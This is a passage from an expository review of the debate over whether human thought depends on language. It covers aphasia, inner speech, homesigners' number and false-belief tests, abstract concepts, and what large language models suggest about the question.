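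Studies of inner speech in aphasia have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. Alexander and colleagues prompted 23 people with aphasia 30 times over three weeks, and the participants reported inner speech at more than 78% of the prompts. But none had severe aphasia, and seven scored in a range that the test labels "latent/no aphasia", so the study provides little evidence about people like G.S.

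Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, tested inner speech objectively by showing people pairs of pictures, such as a box and some socks, and asking them to judge without speaking whether the names rhymed. Eleven people with aphasia averaged 21.6 correct answers out of 40, which is close to guessing, while healthy volunteers averaged 36.4. The patients judged rhymes well when someone else said the words, averaging 8.7 out of 10. Either they could not say the words to themselves, or they could not hold two silent words in mind long enough to compare them.

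This is a problem for Baldo's explanation. All eleven patients had relatively good comprehension, so Baldo and colleagues would expect them to have kept their inner speech. Their rhyming scores were also not clearly related to their scores on tests of planning and attention, although a moderate relation could easily go unnoticed with only eleven people. If these patients really had lost most of their inner speech, inner speech cannot explain why patients like them often reason well.

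### People who report no inner voice

In the supplement to their Nature article, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that only some people report an inner voice, and that this rules out "a strong version" of the idea that thinking requires one. Watumull quotes this argument and replies that it doesn't follow, because people may have inner speech without noticing it. He cites a story Karl Popper told about the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Popper's own manuscripts were full of corrections, but Russell once showed him a manuscript with no corrections for many pages. Popper guessed that Russell had also tried out and rejected many wordings, but very quickly and perhaps unconsciously.

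Watumull's logic is right, since people who report no inner voice are describing their experience, not everything their minds do. But his reply protects the necessity claim only from this one argument. Some mechanism would still have to build the unnoticed inner sentences. If that mechanism is the language network, it should be active when people search for number rules, but it barely is. If the mechanism is somewhere else, Watumull has to fall back on his distinction between competence and performance, which the Russell story doesn't support.

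There is also some doubt about whether anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, all selected from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. Those who reported little inner speech recalled an average of 3.7 out of five unrelated words in the correct position, compared with 4.2 for the others. They also found it harder to judge whether the names of pictures rhymed. The paper is titled *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, but low scores on the questionnaire do not show that these people had no inner speech. A commentary in the same journal, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, makes this objection but accepts the results as an original contribution.

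The groups did not differ on two tasks in which earlier research had suggested that language plays a role. In one, volunteers judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. In the other, they alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), some volunteers kept track of their task by tapping the index finger for one operation and the middle finger for the other, which seems to have replaced words as a reminder. The study could detect only medium or large differences, though, so inner speech may still give people a small advantage at switching between tasks.

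### Occupying the inner voice

Verbal interference experiments don't rely on brain damage or self-report. Researchers had already used the alternating sums in this way. Volunteers add and subtract in turn while repeating something irrelevant aloud, such as the days of the week. They do worse than usual if they have to remember which operation comes next, but not if a symbol or colour shows them. The sums are the same in both versions, so difficulty with calculation can't explain the difference. The natural explanation is that people normally remind themselves with a silent "add" or "subtract", and can't do this while saying something else.

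Baldo and colleagues report a similar effect on problem-solving. Repeating nonsense syllables disrupts healthy people much more than tapping a rhythm does. Damage to neighbouring brain areas cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence than the patients' scores that language helps people solve problems.

Kean and colleagues think that many interference studies don't meet the standard for such a claim. Doing any two things at once is hard, so researchers need a non-verbal second task that is as difficult as the verbal one when people do each alone. The verbal task must then harm the thinking reliably more than the non-verbal task. The non-verbal task must also disrupt something else, since otherwise it may be too weak to disrupt anything. Tapping a rhythm is a sensible control, but if it is easier than repeating syllables, the comparison shows only that harder distractions do more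 harm.

Their other objection, which would apply even to a well-matched study, is that repeating syllables or nonwords mostly occupies the areas that plan and perceive speech, which Fedorenko distinguishes from the language network. A person who is saying "ba, ba, ba" may still have full use of words and syntax. If the repetition disrupts a task, that can show that people use the sounds of speech as a memory aid, but not that they reason in sentences. The objection also works against Fedorenko's side when an experiment finds no interference, because people who reason normally while repeating syllables might still be using the language network.

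## Whether people need language to acquire abstract thought

S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, lost most of their language to brain damage in their forties, after decades of talking, reading and counting. Their results show that an adult can reason after losing language, but not that the two men would have learned to reason as well without ever having it. The scans have the same limit, because every volunteer had learned a language as a child.

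Lupyan and colleagues base their case against Fedorenko on this gap. They argue that words help people think because they are compact and because earlier generations have already invented them. Very few people could invent number words on their own, for example, but children learn them along with the rest of their language. Every vocabulary contains thousands of these ready-made abstractions, and Lupyan and colleagues think people use them to understand the world even when they are not talking to anyone.

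They describe Fedorenko as holding that the role of language is "strictly communicative", which is stronger than the "primarily" in the title of her Nature article. But their argument still conflicts with the article's conclusion that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thinking.

### How a skill can depend on language and later separate from it

Lupyan and colleagues accept that language and reasoning use different brain areas in adults. They suggest that some parts of language, such as handling sounds and syntax, develop their own specialised brain areas with practice. Other skills can then look independent of language even if people could not have acquired them without it. Similarly, many children learn to read by sounding out words, and someone who learned that way can still read after going deaf. Testing that person as an adult would not reveal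 that hearing had helped them learn to read.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that evidence from adult brains cannot rule out an earlier dependence on language. Lupyan and colleagues need other evidence to show that this dependence existed. Some of it comes from experiments in which people have the same experience of several categories but hear names for only some of them. They learn the named categories more easily, which supports the claim that names help people learn categories.

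The psychologist Dedre Gentner goes further in *Language as cognitive tool kit* (2016), arguing that relational concepts are hard to acquire and that children learn many of them with the help of relational words. Fedorenko and colleagues describe some of the evidence. When researchers call a bigger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby", children notice the difference in size and can solve relational problems that they would otherwise fail. But teaching apes or monkeys a symbol for "same" can have a similar effect, so the benefit may come from symbols in general.

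### Deaf people who grew up without a conventional language

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Most of these children eventually learn to sign or get hearing aids or implants, but some never gain access to any language that other people share. They communicate with their families in homesign, a system of gestures that they invent themselves. Homesigners therefore have symbols, and even some grammatical structure, but they lack a language that a community has built up and handed down.

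Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, studied deaf children in Istanbul who used homesign. The children did not use their gestures to express spatial relations. A second group of homesigning children had to match positions in one arrangement with the corresponding positions in another. They did worse than hearing Turkish children whose performance on a different cognitive task had equaled theirs. The comparison links a lack of spatial language to poorer spatial reasoning but cannot show that one caused the other.

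*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested the understanding of false belief in four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35. They had spent their lives watching other people but had almost no schooling. The study compared them with eight hearing Spanish speakers who also had little or no schooling, and with six deaf people who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as schoolchildren.

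Each participant saw three plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and discovered that its cookies were ceramic fakes. A newcomer then arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would pick. The right answer was the plate of four, because the newcomer would believe the cookies were real. In a second test, the participant learned that a matchbox contained a key and had to predict what a newcomer would pair the box with. The right answer was something to light, not a padlock.

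| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Nicaraguan Sign Language users | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners had trouble specifically with predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. When the experimenter photographed a toy duck with an instant camera and then swapped the duck for a truck, they all knew that the print would show the duck, so they could keep in mind a picture that no longer matched the scene.

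The samples are very small, however. Seven of the eighteen participants passed the cookie test. If group membership made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance that all four homesigners were among the eleven who failed. For the matchbox test, the chance is about 33%. At least half of the Spanish speakers also failed each test, though they had heard a full language from birth. Language alone was not enough to pass these tests, and schooling or familiarity with such games may matter too.

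Lupyan and colleagues combine this result with evidence from aphasia. Adults who lose language usually have no marked trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs. If people who never had a shared language do have trouble, that is the pattern to expect if people need language to acquire this ability but not to use it. Lupyan and colleagues add that people mostly learn what others think by being told. Fedorenko could accept this explanation, because it treats language as a means of communication. On a rival theory, children need sentences such as "Maria thinks that the cookies are real" to represent a false belief at all. Homesigners lack both the conversations and the sentences, so the study cannot show which they needed.

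### Exact numbers

Numbers provide the clearest case for the claim that people need language to acquire abstract thought. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) start from the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that humans and other animals share two ways of representing quantity. One tracks up to three objects individually and exactly, and the other roughly estimates larger amounts. Neither can reliably distinguish seven objects from eight.

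Suppose someone puts seven chips on a table and asks another person for the same number. As long as the chips are in view, the person can put one new chip beside each of them without using any numbers. If a cloth covers the chips, the person has to remember how many there were. Someone who can count remembers "seven" and counts out new chips up to that word, but someone who cannot count has only a sense of "about seven" and may put down six or eight.

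Lupyan and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues gave adult homesigners number-matching tasks. Discover reports that the homesigners could not reproduce a stack of chips once it was covered, and that they also had trouble matching visible disks or copying a number of knocks. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) report in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* that the homesigners were very accurate with up to three items and much less accurate above that. Spaepen says in New Scientist's *Without language numbers make no sense* that they're "not wildly off".

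These homesigners lived among people who count and use money, so seeing others use numbers had not been enough for them to learn exact numbers above three. They also had a possible tally in the fingers they held up to communicate about quantities, but Coppola and colleagues say that they showed the right number for sets of up to three and only an approximate one for larger sets. Having symbols for quantities was evidently not enough either. Spaepen suspects that they needed a "count list", the fixed sequence of number words that children learn to recite before they know what the words mean.

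Fedorenko herself published a paper on this question in 2008, *Number as a cognitive technology*, with Gibson, Michael Frank and Daniel Everett. It reports tests of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã speakers matched large sets perfectly when they could see them, but made mistakes when they had to remember them. The lack of number words can therefore explain why homesigners fail when the chips are covered, but not why they make mistakes with visible disks. They may have made those mistakes because nobody had ever shown them that the exact number mattered.

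This evidence supports a limited developmental claim. To handle exact quantities above three, people seem to need a counting system invented by others, which they normally learn through language. The evidence does not support the necessity claim for adults, since some people with severe aphasia can still calculate. It also does not show that the counting system has to be linguistic. Researchers could test this by teaching homesigners to keep tallies without number words and seeing whether they could reproduce a covered set.

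Late exposure to language may affect even how children handle small numbers. Quam and colleagues tested 153 children aged three to seven with a toy elephant that had balls stuck in its trunk. In two trials, the children saw two or three balls go in and some come out, and had to say whether any were left. Children who had heard or seen a language from birth had about 2.6 times the odds of getting both trials right as children exposed later, after adjustment for age and family background. Whether the language was English or American Sign Language made no significant difference. The gap between early and late exposure surprised the researchers, because infants, monkeys and even fish can keep track of such small sets. The result is a correlation based on only two trials per child. Adult homesigners usually succeed with small sets, so language can hardly be a requirement for handling them.

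### Fedorenko's replies

Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language is harmful. They expect this because language is a critical source of information about the world, and some kinds of reasoning develop late without it. But they say people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, so complex thought without language is not "fundamentally impossible". The article cites the linguist Ray Jackendoff for these abilities but gives no test scores.

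This is a good answer to the view that all complex thought depends on language, but a weaker one to the claim about exact numbers. The homesigners in Spaepen's study may well have been able to learn mathematics if someone had taught them a counting system, as Lupyan and colleagues would expect.

Fedorenko also replies that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. She and her colleagues argue that the two should overlap at first if children begin by thinking with their language areas. But the evidence they cite concerns children of about four, who have been talking for years. They say that toddlers are difficult to scan, and that what these areas do before a child learns language is an open question. If the separation emerges during the first years of talking, that would be consistent with Lupyan's account.

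Kean and colleagues are more cautious about logic. They say that their study of adults does not address how children learn to reason, and leave open whether children need exposure to language to do so. Some researchers report that infants who cannot yet talk can reason by elimination, concluding that an object must be in one place because it is not in the other. Others have found that children fail simple problems like this as late as two and a half. Those failures might mean that children need some language first, or only that they find it hard to keep track of the task.

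Kean and colleagues also reply more generally that people learn many concepts by seeing things, but nobody concludes that they use the visual system to think, and that learning a concept through language is no different. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) adds that facts people learn through language need not stay in the language network. The network responds as strongly to the nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog, so its response does not seem to depend on whether a sentence is true or plausible.

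The comparison with vision refutes the idea that people must think in sentences because they learned from sentences. Lupyan and colleagues do not hold that idea, and write that the effects of language "do not imply that the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". The comparison does not settle their main question of whether people could have acquired the same concepts in another way. For vision, the answer is often yes. People born blind learn most of what sighted people know about how animals look, though colour is an exception, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. They learn it largely from language. The homesigners' trouble with numbers suggests that watching other people substitutes for language much less well than language substitutes for vision.

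The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that adults can reason without forming sentences, and Kean and colleagues say that language "can certainly facilitate learning of certain ideas", including abstract logical ones. They still disagree about whether there are concepts that people can't acquire without learning a language, and whether words help people think in ways that other symbols could not.

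Fedorenko's group grants that words compress information and can hold the intermediate results of a calculation. To multiply 17 by 6, a person might work out 10 × 6, keep "sixty" in mind, work out 7 × 6, and add 42. But the person could write down "60" instead, and a diagram can serve the same purpose in logic problems. Kean and colleagues say that nobody knows whether language is better than these alternatives, because researchers have not compared them carefully. Such comparisons would also have to consider how people learned the alternatives. Children usually learn the word "nine" before the numeral "9", so an adult who calculates with numerals alone may still have needed number words to learn how.

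### Democracy and other abstract concepts

Numerals and diagrams are little help with a concept like democracy. Guy Dove, a philosopher who calls language an enhancement of thought, says in The New York Times, "When we're thinking about democracy, we might rehearse conversations about democracy." People can't point to democracy as they can to a dog, and they learn about it largely by hearing others explain and argue over it.

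The psychologist Anna Borghi and her colleagues hold a similar view. *A Future of Words* (Borghi, 2020) starts from the theory that people understand concepts partly by reactivating what they have seen, felt and done. This theory explains "hammer" better than "freedom", because the situations that people call freedom have little in common that can be seen or touched. Borghi and her colleagues therefore propose that people rely more on language and on other people to learn abstract words than to learn concrete ones. They think that, as a result, language areas in the brain contribute more to abstract concepts than to concrete ones even in adults.

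Borghi also describes evidence that names can help people use physical objects. In a virtual-reality experiment, volunteers learned to use six unfamiliar tools and heard names for three of them. They were faster and more accurate at using the named tools, but the names made no difference when they only had to move a tool somewhere. Apparently the names helped them remember what each tool was for.

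Dove's academic theory goes further than his remark in the newspaper. As Borghi describes it, language begins as an external technology and becomes "an integrated part" of the brain's system of concepts. If so, people who lose their language after a stroke should also lose some of their grasp of democracy or justice, whereas Fedorenko would expect them to keep it unless the stroke had damaged other areas too. Researchers could test this by showing people with severe aphasia short silent films of groups making decisions and asking them to sort the films by whether everyone had a say. They would also need to include equally difficult films about concrete matters, because a patient might fail for reasons unrelated to abstract concepts.

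Brain scans of healthy people are harder to interpret here. Casto and colleagues give the example of a sentence about democracies resisting authoritarian threats. They think the language network gives a reader only a shallow understanding of it, based on how people usually talk about such things, and that other brain areas supply the rest. If the language network were active while someone thought about democracy, this could mean that the concept partly consists of words, as Dove and Borghi believe, or that the person was silently rehearsing a conversation while the thinking happened in other brain areas.

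### The argument from language models

Lupyan and colleagues also appeal to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. These models have almost no ability to reason systematically before training, but afterwards they can answer questions on nearly any subject. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that language contains a compressed description of the world, from which a good enough learner can recover much of what people know.

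Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, makes a similar argument about reasoning. He says that the only artificial systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and thinks this is because language leaves out so much detail. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. A system that predicts what comes next therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider in a text than in a video. Rothschild accepts that human thinking may be different, and that people might have shaped language to fit abilities they already had.

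Fedorenko's side draws the opposite conclusion from the same models. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish formal competence (producing fluent, grammatical language) from functional competence (using language to reason and get things done). Early models were much better at formal competence, and Mahowald told The New York Times that fluent text "may or may not have coherent underlying thought". Lupyan and colleagues reply that a model may well use different mechanisms for grammar and for medical diagnosis, but it still learned to diagnose patients from text.

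Any argument that relies on language models being bad at formal reasoning is now out of date. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

This success does not show that people think in language. A model trained on text may reason in some other form, and Xie and Alanwar report that models reasoning with internal numerical states do better on several tasks than models that write out their steps in words. Nor does it show that children need language to learn abstract concepts. By the age of 20, a person has encountered 30 million to 400 million words, while a large language model trains on at least a thousand times as many. Children also see, touch and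 move things, and may learn from this what a model can only get from text. The failures of earlier models were equally weak evidence for Fedorenko's claim, because they may have come from how those models were built and trained.

Lupyan and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would train similar networks with and without language and compare them on tasks that involve no words. They predict that the networks without language would match other animals but struggle with analogies and reasoning about other minds. If they are right, language matters for networks of that kind, but a child, who starts with a different brain and learns from much less text, might still acquire abstract thought without it.
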